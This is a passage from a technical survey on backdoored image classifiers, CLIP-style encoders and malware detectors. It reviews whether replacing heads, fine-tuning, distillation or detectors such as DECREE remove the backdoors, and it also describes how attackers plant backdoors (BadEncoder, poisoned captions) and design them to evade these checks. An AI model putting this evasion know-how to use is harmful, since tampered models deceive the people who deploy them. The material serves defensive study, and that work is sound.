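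In more recent tests, fine-tuning every layer also defeated the latent backdoor. Jin and colleagues tried the attack on newer image encoders, with the buyer fine-tuning all layers to classify aerial photographs into 45 types of scene. The attack success rate was 2.3% with one encoder and 1.9% with another. A perfect network with no backdoor would score 2.2% if parking lots, the target class, made up one in 45 of the test images. On a second set of aerial photographs, the stricter flip rate was below 1% for all three encoders they tried.

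Clean accuracy on the first set was 92% to 93%, so full fine-tuning evidently did not ruin these networks. But that buyer had about 420 training images per class, compared with about 90 in Yao's face task. Jin and colleagues also give no results for the latent attack with frozen layers, which would have confirmed that the backdoor had been successfully implanted in these encoders. Full fine-tuning does not remove every backdoor, since their own attack survives it.

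## Image classifiers: how many layers have to be replaced

In the experiments on traffic signs and faces, the buyer reinitialized layers at only one depth. Wang and colleagues varied the depth in *Trap and Replace*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and a network with 13 convolutional layers and one linear layer. In most of their attacks, they put a trigger on 10% of the training images and relabeled them "airplane". They then froze the lower layers, reinitialized the upper ones and trained these on a clean set 5% the size of the training set, about 250 images per class.

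### The buyer's case

Only one of their comparisons matches the position of someone who receives a finished network. In it, they took a network trained in the ordinary way on the poisoned images and replaced its last three layers (two convolutional and one linear), for each of four attacks.

| Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
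| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible noise | Changed | 100.00% | 99.99% | 89.3% | 85.1% |
| Watermark | Changed | 99.61% | 51.87% | 89.5% | 84.3% |
| Faint wave pattern | Correct | 99.93% | 26.96% | 89.3% | 84.0% |
| Small patch, with added noise | Correct | 90.42% | 45.81% | 86.4% | 84.3% |

Even the best of these results is poor. A network with 84% accuracy and no backdoor would mistake about 2% of the other images for airplanes if its errors were spread evenly, so 27% is more than ten times what the buyer should expect. The buyer also loses two to five percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

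### Why the four attacks differ

For the invisible noise trigger, Wang and colleagues plotted the features that the frozen layers produced. The features of cars with the trigger were among those of clean airplanes, well away from those of clean cars. This is the same collision as in the worked example, and it explains the 99.99%.

The paper has no such plot for the other three attacks, so any explanation of the lower rates is a guess. The labels may matter, because the poisoned images in the last two attacks were real airplanes with correct labels, and the network was never trained to classify a car as an airplane. The trigger might therefore move a car only part of the way towards the airplanes. But the watermark attack, like the invisible noise attack, used changed labels, and its success rate still fell by half.

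The depth at which a backdoor takes effect may also matter. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, followed triggered images through two kinds of image network under six attacks. The networks' internal representations of these images stayed apart from those of clean images of the target class until some layer in the upper half, then moved towards them. If part of that shift happens in the layers the buyer replaces, retraining should not reproduce that part.

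Chance may also matter if some of these triggers use a separate channel. Wang and colleagues repeated their full defence with three random seeds but report no repeats for the buyer's case. Repeats there would have helped to distinguish a separate channel from a collision.

The results might also be better for a backdoor added to an already trained network, whereas these networks learned the task and the backdoor together, from scratch. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained from scratch in this way with one that was pretrained on clean data before it saw poisoned images. Triggered images formed a fairly isolated cluster in the pretrained network but were mixed in with clean ones in the other. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) swapped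 layers between clean and tampered copies of a network and found that a backdoor added after training can sit in one or a few late layers. Replacing the upper layers may therefore work better if the network was clean until someone tampered with it at the end, but a buyer has no way of knowing whether that happened.

The number of layers to replace also depends on the type of network. *InverTune* (2025) examined image encoders of the CLIP family, which learn from pictures paired with captions. The backdoor's effect was concentrated in the final layer of the convolutional encoders, but in a transformer with twelve blocks it was spread out and strongest in the fourth and fifth. A buyer who replaced the upper half of that transformer would keep both blocks.

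### Keeping the backdoor out of the lower layers

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose changes the original training. While the network learns to classify, a second head tries to redraw the input image from the features at the cut. Training minimizes

classification loss + λ × reconstruction loss

where λ sets how much the redrawing counts. The reconstruction loss is mostly the difference between the original and redrawn images, plus a small penalty that favors smooth pictures. Afterwards they discard the second head and replace the classification head as before.

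They reason that redrawing makes the lower layers keep detailed information about what the image shows, while the trigger, which is easier to learn, ends up in the unprotected head. In the worked example, if a triggered car had exactly the same features as an airplane, the second head could not redraw it as a car, so a good reconstruction rules out an exact collision. The features may still record the trigger's presence in a separate channel.

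With the weight λ at 10, replacing three layers reduced attack success to 0.72% for the invisible noise, 12.01% for the watermark, 0.01% for the wave pattern and 5.37% for the patch. Replacing the layers and adding the reconstruction task were both necessary. Adding the task but keeping the old head left success rates between 92% and 99.96%. With λ at 1, attack success for the invisible noise was 54%. Raising λ from 10 to 20 did not improve security further and lowered accuracy by almost three points.

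### Security against accuracy

They then tried cutting the network at different layers, keeping the reconstruction task each time. The second column is an estimate based on the standard layer sizes for this network design. The next four columns show the attack success rate for each trigger, and the last shows clean accuracy averaged over the four attacks, with the range in brackets.

| Layers replaced | Share of weights replaced | Blended pattern | Invisible noise | Smooth pattern | Watermark | Clean accuracy |
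| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4% | 97.4% | 99.99% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 87.8% (87.5 to 88.0) |
| 3 | 43% | 10.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 82.9% (80.0 to 84.0) |
| 5 | 75% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 75.0% (73.5 to 77.4) |

Replacing only the linear layer did almost nothing to remove the backdoor, even when the lower layers had been trained to resist it. Wang and colleagues say that a head this small can't hold the whole backdoor. A linear layer only computes weighted sums, so during the poisoned training the layers beneath it had to learn nearly all of the backdoor, producing airplane-like features for a triggered car. A new linear layer trained on clean airplanes learns to respond to much the same features.

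Replacing three layers instead of one lowered accuracy by about five points on average and removed most of the backdoor. Replacing five lowered accuracy by another eight points. The two extra layers clearly helped against the blended pattern but hardly helped against the others, and the watermark trigger was slightly more effective than with three layers replaced. Replacing two or four layers was not tested.

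The loss of accuracy depends on how much trusted data the buyer has. For the invisible noise, with three layers replaced, accuracy was 84% with 2,500 clean images, 83% with 1,250, 77% with 500 and 72% with 250. Attack success stayed below 1% throughout, so extra trusted data improved accuracy but made little difference to security. The loss also depends on the task. Averaged over all the attacks tested, the defence reduced accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 but only about one point on German traffic signs, where accuracy stayed at 95%.

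A buyer can't use this table to choose how many layers to replace, because Wang and colleagues ran no such series on networks with ordinary training. In the earlier result, replacing three layers was not enough, at least against the invisible noise, so the buyer would have to replace more, and 2,500 images are too few to train that many new layers well.

These success rates are for the trigger the attacker used in training, and other patterns may still work after that trigger fails. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested defences that repair a finished network without replacing its head. Even where the original trigger did no better than chance, patterns they computed for the repaired network succeeded more than 90% of the time. Computing these patterns required full access to the network. A standard method for fooling neural networks, with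 or without a backdoor, worked about as well, so some of these successes may be due to the networks' ordinary fragility rather than a remaining backdoor.

### Who can use the remedy

Because the reconstruction task has to run during the original training, a buyer of a finished network can only ask the supplier to include it. An honest supplier with poisoned data might agree, which would benefit the buyer, but a dishonest supplier could agree and then leave the task out.

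Zhu and colleagues' own defence also requires control of the training, though it needs no trusted data. During training, they add a small side branch that runs straight from the input to the classifier, steer the backdoor into it, and delete the branch at the end.

A buyer with two or more finished networks of the same design, trained for related tasks, can instead combine parts of them into one network, as Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) do in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*. They argue that a backdoor usually depends on particular parts, and that these are seldom the same parts in two tampered networks. Because the parts are already trained, the buyer needs only 20 to 50 clean images per class to choose among the possible combinations. This avoids much of the accuracy problem, provided the buyer can find a suitable second network.

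### An attacker who aims below the cut

Wang and colleagues also tried Yao's latent backdoor. They planted it at three depths and replaced the last three layers each time.

| Where the attacker aimed | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, with reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input of the linear layer | 93.64% | 4.32% |
| Input of the first replaced layer | 90.62% | 4.56% |
| Two layers lower | 84.65% | 0.68% |

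Clean accuracy was between 82% and 85% in all six cases. The first row is the most discouraging for a buyer because the backdoor survived even though the attacker had targeted a point among the layers that the defender later replaced. Planting the backdoor had changed all the layers below that point, including the ones the defender kept.

The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Yao and colleagues designed the latent backdoor three years before this defence existed, so they did not design it to get around the reconstruction task. The test also depends on the task running as intended, which an attacker who controls the training could prevent.

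### Random weights at different depths

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, started with finished networks, as a buyer must. They reinitialized a random share of the weights in each layer, about 20% of the network overall, rather than replacing every layer above a chosen point. They then trained all the layers to match the delivered network's outputs on 2,500 clean, unlabeled images. Before this treatment, the networks had an average attack success rate of 97.2% across six attacks on CIFAR-10 and an average clean accuracy of 92.7%.

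When most of the new random weights went into the upper layers, attack success fell to 3.7% and accuracy to 91.6%. When most went into the lower layers, the figures were 2.1% and 86.3%. Concentrating the new weights in the lower layers was therefore, if anything, slightly better at suppressing the backdoor in this experiment. The main reason to replace the upper layers instead is that the buyer can retrain them with less loss of accuracy. These attack success rates are much lower than those in Wang's test of the buyer's case, but the two procedures differ in several ways, including that Pang and colleagues let every layer change.

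At the extreme, a buyer reinitializes all the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that after full retraining on photographs of faces, a backdoor learned from poisoned images had no more effect than in a network that never had one, but a backdoor built into the network's structure still cut accuracy to chance whenever the trigger was present.

### How much of the backdoor is in the head

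*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, published in May 2026, describes a detector that seems at first to contradict these findings, because it examines only the head and catches nearly every backdoor. The tester feeds random numbers into the head in place of features and records the scores. The scores are spread fairly evenly over the classes if the classifier is clean, but tend to favor the attacker's target class if it is backdoored. On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, the detector caught 99.03% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per classifier.

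So ordinary poisoning almost always leaves a trace in the head. According to the paper, this happens because a trigger tends to push features in a direction that clean images hardly use, and training then adjusts the head to favor the target class in that direction. But two of the paper's own tests suggest that the backdoor doesn't depend on the head, despite this trace.

In one experiment, the attacker trained a clean network, then froze its head and trained only the layers below on poisoned data. The backdoor worked as well as before, and clean accuracy dropped by less than one point. Detection fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on German traffic signs. Feeding the random numbers in one block lower brought detection back to about 90%. The lower layers can evidently contain the whole backdoor when the head is frozen.

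The other test used classifiers whose heads had been trained by users on top of backdoored encoders. The detector flagged 119 of 120 such classifiers and none of the 60 clean ones. The attacker had not trained these heads, so they must have acquired the mark from the encoders' features.

Together with Wang's results, this suggests that ordinary training puts the backdoor in both the head and the kept layers, and that a new head can acquire it again from those layers. The buyer can easily check for this by probing the new head after retraining it. A sign of the backdoor there would suggest that it came from the kept layers. The threshold for an alarm is hard to set, however, because the researchers calibrated theirs on 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, which a single buyer is unlikely to have. An attacker who expects the check can also design the backdoor to evade it.

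## Image classifiers: a new head followed by tuning of the kept layers

When Wang and colleagues froze the kept layers, the new head often relearned the backdoor. A buyer can instead replace the head and also tune the kept layers. This stopped the latent backdoor in the face recognition task, but backdoors from ordinary poisoning are often harder to remove this way.

Min and colleagues compared five ways of tuning a backdoored ResNet-18, whose head is a single linear layer. The defender had 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set. The table gives average percentages over four attacks, each tested with 1% and with 0.5% of the training images poisoned.

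| Method | Head at the start | What the buyer trains | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | Supplier's | Nothing | 89.9 | 94.7 |
| Linear probing | Supplier's | Head only | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | Supplier's | All layers | 74.4 | 92.6 |
| FT-init | Random | All layers | 52.6 | 93.6 |
| FE-tuning | Random | Kept layers only | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | Random | All layers, with a penalty | 0.4 | 93.3 |

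FT-init, the procedure most buyers would think of, puts a new head on the network and then trains every layer. On average it left more than half of the attacks' success, but the results varied widely. The attack success rate afterwards was 7% for an invisible pattern that had worked only half the time before retraining, and 96% for an attack whose poisoned images had correct labels.

### Fewer poisoned images, harder removal

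The two methods that start from the supplier's head did much better when the attacker had poisoned more of the data. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, linear probing cut attack success to below 5% for all four attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

Min and colleagues explain this by plotting the features for one attack, which blends a faint picture into the image. Triggered images formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class when 10% of the images were poisoned, but mixed with them when 1% were. In the worked example's terms, the network with 10% poisoning resembles a separate channel, and the one with 1% resembles a collision, which a new head can't undo.

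The poisoning rate is not a reliable guide, though, and a buyer wouldn't know it anyway. Wang and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the images, and their invisible noise trigger still produced a collision. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, also with 10% of the images poisoned, a blended-picture trigger still worked 96% of the time after full fine-tuning.

### Moving the head to move the features

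Feature Shift Tuning starts from a random head and trains the whole network to minimize

classification loss + α ⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here w holds the new head's weights and w_old the supplier's. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ multiplies each new weight by the old weight in the same position and sums the results. It is largest when the new head equals the old one, near zero for a random head, and most negative when the new head is the old one with every sign flipped. The factor α, 0.2 on CIFAR-10, sets how strongly this penalty counts. The condition on the right keeps the new weight vector the same length as the old one. Without it, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by enlarging the weights.

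The penalty acts only on the head, but it changes the features indirectly:

1. At each training step, the penalty subtracts a small multiple of the old weights from the new ones. Since the length is fixed, the head has to turn away from its old direction.
2. The supplied features suited the old head. The turned head scores them badly, so the loss on clean images rises.
3. To bring the loss down again, training changes the kept layers until clean images of each class line up with that class's new weights.
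4. No triggered image takes part in this, so nothing trains the triggered features to follow the target class to its new position.

Step 4 is not guaranteed, because a change to the kept layers could shift triggered and clean images in the same way. But in Min and colleagues' plots after tuning, the two groups had separated.

The same steps may explain why FT-init is weaker. When its training starts, the old features are still in place and a head much like the old one classifies them well, so training can move the head back towards the old one and barely change the features. FE-tuning prevents this by freezing the random head, so that only the features can adapt. But random weights arrange the classes poorly, which lowers accuracy. Feature Shift Tuning discourages only the old arrangement, so the head can still learn another good one.

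Feature Shift Tuning reduced the attack success rate to 3.1% or less in all 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate tested on CIFAR-10. The tuning took ten passes through the clean images, and the overall attack success rate was still below 2% with only 50 images. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports effective removal with a similarly small share of clean data, 0.1%. Its method widens the gap between the scores of the backdoored class and the others, then prunes.

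The method depends on identifying the head correctly. VGG19, an older design, ends in several linear layers, and applying the penalty to only the last one failed to remove the backdoors. Applying it to all of them reduced average attack success to 6.2%.

### Where a plain new head was enough

On other data and a larger network, the ranking of the methods changed. Each cell gives average attack success, then clean accuracy, in percent.

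| Data and network | No defence | FT-init | FE-tuning | Feature Shift Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.8 / 94.1 | 43.9 / 93.4 | 11.8 / 91.5 | 0.5 / 93.1 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 82.1 / 97.4 | 67.0 / 97.3 | 43.9 / 95.2 | 0.4 / 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin transformer | 87.4 / 85.4 | 0.4 / 80.3 | 0.3 / 72.3 | 0.3 / 80.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin transformer | 95.4 / 85.2 | 1.9 / 80.4 | 0.0 / 71.5 | 0.2 / 79.7 |

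(For FE-tuning on CIFAR-100, the paper prints an average of 32.56%, but its nine individual results average 0.33%.)

On the traffic signs, attack success under FT-init and FE-tuning rose again as training continued. The network was recovering the backdoor from clean images, so a buyer who trained it longer as a precaution would have made the attack more effective.

On the Swin transformer, FT-init removed the backdoors almost entirely but lowered accuracy by about five points. Min and colleagues attribute the difference from the ResNets to the larger network and datasets. Another possible explanation is that the transformer learned the backdoor late, when it already had good features. The researchers trained the ResNets from scratch on poisoned data, whereas the transformer had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before they gave it ten passes through poisoned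 data at a low learning rate. Their experiments can't separate the two explanations, but earlier work on watermarks suggests that timing matters.

### Triggers planted early and triggers planted late

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, planted a response meant to survive retraining, so that a network's owner could prove that a copy was stolen. They assigned random labels to 100 abstract images and trained networks to give those labels. These networks gave the assigned label for all 100 images, while an unrelated CIFAR-10 network did so for 7% of them.

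They then tried to remove the mark in four ways, using as much clean data as the original training:

- tuning the last layer from its supplied weights, with the rest frozen
- tuning all layers from their supplied weights
- reinitializing the last layer and training only that layer
- reinitializing the last layer and training all layers, which is FT-init

Each procedure was tested on networks trained on the trigger images from the start and on finished networks that were taught them afterwards. Networks trained on the images from the start kept roughly the same accuracy on them under all four procedures. Trigger responses added to a finished network survived no better, and often worse. On CIFAR-100, reinitializing the last layer and training all the layers removed much of what had been added later.

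In a second test, Adi and colleagues took a network marked from the start, added a second mark using 100 new trigger images, and then retrained the network. Accuracy on the new images dropped sharply, while the original mark remained and became slightly stronger.

The early mark survived under a new last layer on frozen features, even though that layer never saw the trigger images. If the network had represented the triggers with separate features, the new layer would have labelled them more or less at random and been right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. It got nearly all of them right, so it must have received features close to those of the assigned classes, as in a collision. This is probably because a network that learns the task and the triggers together builds features that serve both. A network that learns the triggers later can add separate features for them, which fits the isolated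 clusters that Zhu and colleagues found in pretrained networks.

The parallel with backdoors is limited because a watermark needs the network to memorize 100 particular images, while a backdoor has to work on any image that contains the trigger. Adi and colleagues also put the original output layer back before checking whether the watermark had survived retraining on a different dataset. With that layer restored, networks marked on CIFAR-10 still gave 72% of the assigned labels, those marked on CIFAR-100 gave 62%, and one marked on ImageNet gave 24%. These figures measure how much the lower layers retained, not how the network would behave with a buyer's own head.

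The original study also used a low learning rate, 0.001. *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure that tunes all layers from their supplied weights, and doubled the learning rate every 20 passes through the data. Almost nothing changed at 0.001. The effect became noticeable at around 0.005, and removing the mark took an even higher rate. So the mark lasted partly because the training steps were small. Small steps can't explain the difference between early and late triggers, however, because both kinds of network went through the same procedures.

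Larger learning rates can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 training set, removing the watermark could lower accuracy by 5%. Chen and colleagues reduced this loss by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the main task and by adding unlabeled images, which they labeled with the watermarked network. Larger learning rates also don't always remove backdoors. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned at rates of 0.01 to 0.03, most of their backdoors at low poisoning rates survived.

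### Why fine-tuning stops too early

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* examines how far the weights have to move. The experiment started with networks carrying one of four backdoors and fine-tuned each on all the available clean images. It then followed a straight line through the weights,

θ(t) = θ_start + t (θ_tuned − θ_start)

so that t = 0 is the delivered network, t = 1 the fine-tuned one, and t = 2 a point twice as far out in the same direction. At each point the researchers measured the loss on clean images and the backdoor loss, which is low as long as the trigger works.

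Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, while the backdoor loss stayed flat for three of the four attacks. Somewhat beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success fell, with little harm to clean performance. Fine-tuning moved the network in a useful direction but stopped too soon, because training on clean images no longer pushes the network further once it classifies them well.

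If the attacker's training has minimized the backdoor loss, the slope at that point is zero, so near it the loss grows approximately with the square of the distance the weights move. Moving them twice as far raises the loss about four times as much, which is why distance matters so much.

The paper's own method therefore pushes the weights of the linear layers as far from their supplied values as it can while holding their length fixed and keeping the clean loss below a threshold. This is closely related to Feature Shift Tuning. When both heads have length C,

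‖w − w_old‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w_old⟩

so a greater distance and a smaller inner product are the same thing. The main differences are that this method starts from the supplier's head instead of a random one and stops trying to improve clean performance once it is good enough.

With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced average attack success over seven attacks from 96.9% to 0.5%, compared with 38.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was about 92% with both. Putting more weight on clean performance can bring a backdoor back. Against the blended-picture attack, quadrupling that weight raised clean accuracy from 92.3% to 92.8% but also raised attack success from 0.2% to 23.4%.

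According to the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, changing the weights in any one of ten layers of an 18-layer network countered the backdoors, but the last three layers preserved accuracy best. An attacker can prepare for this kind of defence by training the backdoor to tolerate weight changes. In the strongest such test with a blended picture, attack success was 82% after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.6% after Feature Shift Tuning and 2.7% after the distance method.

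### Malware classifiers

In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) tried all five of Min's methods on networks that detect malware. The attackers wanted malware carrying the trigger to pass as harmless. The defender had clean data amounting to 10% of the training set.

On a collection of Windows programs, every method left attack success above 99%. The attacker had built the trigger from the features that most strongly suggest a harmless program, and almost 90% of malware carrying it got past a network trained without poisoned examples. Retraining on clean data can't be expected to remove a weakness that is present without poisoning, so this result is weak evidence about how well retraining removes backdoors.

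The Android test is more informative. The attacker protected a single malware family, and the trigger had no effect on a network without the backdoor. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Poisoned share of training data | No defence | Full fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning | Feature Shift Tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 82.9 | 81.5 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 81.1 |
| 1% | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 98.8 |
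| 2% | 99.5 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5% | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 56.1 | 1.9 |

Clean accuracy stayed close to 98.6% throughout. Feature Shift Tuning, which had worked at every poisoning rate on images, failed here at the two lowest rates. Results for the other two methods with a new head were erratic, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the random starting weights.

Trusted data can help a backdoor survive even when it is correctly labelled and free of tampering. Methods that rely on a new head had more trouble keeping the backdoor from returning when they used larger sets of clean data. One suggested explanation is that malware authors reuse code, so programs without the trigger can share some of its features, and training on them may restore the backdoor.

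The paper's own method looks for neurons whose activity seems abnormal and reverses the direction of training for them. It reduced attack success on the Android data to between 0.9% and 13.3% and lowered accuracy by about two points.

### Random weights in every layer

Pang and colleagues disturbed the features in another way, by combining random weights in every layer with distillation from the delivered network. In their preferred version, the share of random weights rose from 1% in the lowest layers of a ResNet-18 to 27% in the last two blocks, and was 10% in the linear head.

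The unlabeled images can even show the wrong kind of object. The table gives results, in percent, for the CIFAR-10 networks over six attacks. Attack success initially averaged about 97%.

| Unlabeled images | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 from CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 91.6 |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 92.1 |
| 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet | 15.3 | 61.8 | 91.1 |
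| 20,000 from ImageNet | 9.7 | 22.6 | 92.0 |
| 2,500 of traffic signs | 18.0 | 83.9 | 82.6 |

With images from the right source, the method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 labelled images, which left average attack success at 21.3%. The gap was widest for an attack that used correctly labelled poisoned images, which succeeded 1.8% of the time after the method and 97.1% after fine-tuning. For networks that classify traffic signs, attack success was 0.5% after the method and 54.9% after fine-tuning.

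Using images from other sources was riskier. The 83.9% figure is for a trigger that slightly warps the picture, and Pang and colleagues suspect that the simple circles and triangles of traffic signs set off the same response. If so, the original network produced backdoored outputs during distillation and the new one learned them. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 images improved accuracy but made the warping trigger more effective.

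The four attacks that used wrong labels poisoned 10% of the images, and Min and colleagues found that even linear probing could work at that rate. The method's performance at lower poisoning rates is therefore unknown. The method also relies on the suspect network as a teacher, which is a weakness if the attacker designed the trigger to survive distillation.

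## Image encoders: when the buyer always trains the head

In the experiments on classifiers, the buyer discarded a head that the supplier had trained. An encoder comes without a head, so training one on trusted data is normal use and adds no protection against a backdoor that the supplier designed to work with a head the buyer trains.

Suppliers usually train encoders without class labels. In contrastive learning, a common method, the encoder learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP in a similar way, matching the features of 400 million pictures to those of their captions. Without classes in training, an attacker has no output class to target. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a 2026 survey, notes that attacks on such encoders instead change the arrangement of the features,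 which the buyer keeps.

### A picture as the target

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, planted a backdoor of this kind. The attacker starts with a clean encoder and a reference image, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. The attacker then trains the encoder further so that every image with the trigger gets much the same features as the truck, while other images keep roughly the features they had. This requires some unlabelled images, but no access to the buyer's data or training. As in the worked example, the features collide, so a head that recognizes the truck will tend to call any triggered image a truck.

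Jia and colleagues trained heads with two hidden layers on clean images for three tasks: classifying German traffic signs, house numbers, and the ten kinds of animals and vehicles in STL-10. They used a small encoder of their own, trained on CIFAR-10, and copies of two public encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google trained on ImageNet. They planted the backdoors in these copies themselves, so the results don't show that the versions OpenAI and Google released contain backdoors. All figures are percentages.

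| Encoder | Buyer's task | Attack success, clean encoder | Attack success, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 2.8 | 98.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 37.5 | 99.1 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 10.4 | 99.7 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| Google | Traffic signs | 5.5 | 98.9 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
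| Google | House numbers | 32.3 | 99.9 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Google | STL-10 | 10.2 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| CLIP | Traffic signs | 5.4 | 99.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| CLIP | House numbers | 20.8 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| CLIP | STL-10 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 96.7 |

The clean encoders show high attack success rates on house numbers because the target digit is the most common one. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. With the small encoder it rose by 11 points on house numbers, so a buyer choosing between the clean and backdoored versions by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the attacker's extra training happened to improve the features for these cluttered pictures.

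The attack depends on how the buyer's head classifies the reference image. Attack success was 99.7% with one truck photograph as the reference, but only 11.6% and 0.2% with two others, which the head misclassified. The attacker can reduce this risk by using several references, and all three together gave 99.2%. As with the latent backdoor, a more accurate head makes the attack more reliable.

CLIP can also classify pictures without a trained head. The user writes a description of each class, and CLIP assigns each picture to the class whose description has features most similar to the picture's. Used this way, the backdoored CLIP gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 99.8% of triggered images on all three tasks.

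### What an honest supplier can pass on

A supplier can also deliver a backdoored encoder without knowing it. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned pictures from the web. In 300 of the pairs (0.01%), the picture carried a small patch and the caption described the target class. When the models then classified pictures by matching them to text descriptions, adding the patch produced the target class about half the time. Earlier attacks that kept the labels correct needed to poison about 1% of the training images to backdoor an ordinary classifier.

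Making the model misclassify one particular picture took even fewer poisoned pairs. An attack using three in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time on a classification task with 1,000 possible labels.

Carlini and Terzis found that training a new linear head on clean pictures sometimes stopped the patch from working, even though it worked when the model classified by description using the same features. They leave the reason open, but the poisoned captions may pull triggered pictures towards the features of the target's descriptions, while a new head learns from the features of the target's pictures. Liu and Zhang (2025) reported a measurement consistent with this in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. They repeated the attack on two CLIP encoders and compared the features of triggered pictures with those of a picture of the target. The cosine similarity,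 which is 1 for features that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, rose by only about 0.03 at most.

Training a new head also weakens other attacks that poison the pretraining data. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained heads on clean data for encoders from several published attacks. When the attacker had only poisoned the pretraining images, attack success was between 7% and 58%, compared with 98% or more for BadEncoder, where the attacker retrains the encoder. A new head therefore gives a buyer some protection if the supplier unknowingly used poisoned images, but an attack success rate of 58% is far too high for the buyer to rely on a new head.

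Backdoors from poisoned pretraining data are also hard to isolate. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), the encoder learns the trigger and the normal features of the target class from the same poisoned images. The features of triggered images therefore mix with those of clean images in that class, which makes it harder to use defences that look for a separate cluster.

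### Inspecting the encoder before training a head

Common backdoor scanners work class by class, so a buyer who trains the head and then scans the finished classifier can miss a backdoor whose target is not a class in the buyer's task. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor aimed at the digit one and trained three classifiers on the encoder. Two scanners flagged the house-number classifier but not the ones for traffic signs and STL-10. The backdoor may still do harm in those two, because triggered images share nearly the same features and will probably all get the same label.

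Even on the right task, a scan can barely raise an alarm, or raise none. Neural Cleanse, which has an alarm threshold of 2, gave Feng's house-number classifier a score of 2.18, but Jia and colleagues got 1.34 for theirs.

DECREE, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, needs no head and no labels. It relies on how alike a backdoor makes the triggered images. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between different images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, adding the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for the smallest patch that brings the similarity up to 0.99, and then computes

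size of the patch ÷ largest possible size of an image

where size is the sum of the absolute values. A ratio below 0.1 means that a small patch is enough to make all images look alike to the encoder, which suggests a backdoor.

Across 444 encoders, DECREE detected 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. It took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. The search can use images from outside the pretraining data, which matters for CLIP because OpenAI has not released its training set.

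However, these backdoors were all strong and used patches as triggers. DECREE can miss triggers that cover the whole image and some stealthier attacks. Feng and colleagues also built an encoder to evade their own test by making triggered images less alike. The encoder passed with a score of 0.14, but attack success fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

### Tuning the encoder or copying it

A buyer who doesn't trust the encoder can change it before adding a head. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of doing this with 2,000 clean images, 4% of the pretraining data. The table gives averages for the BadEncoder attack over six combinations of encoder and task.

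| What the buyer does to the encoder | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97.7% | 76.3% |
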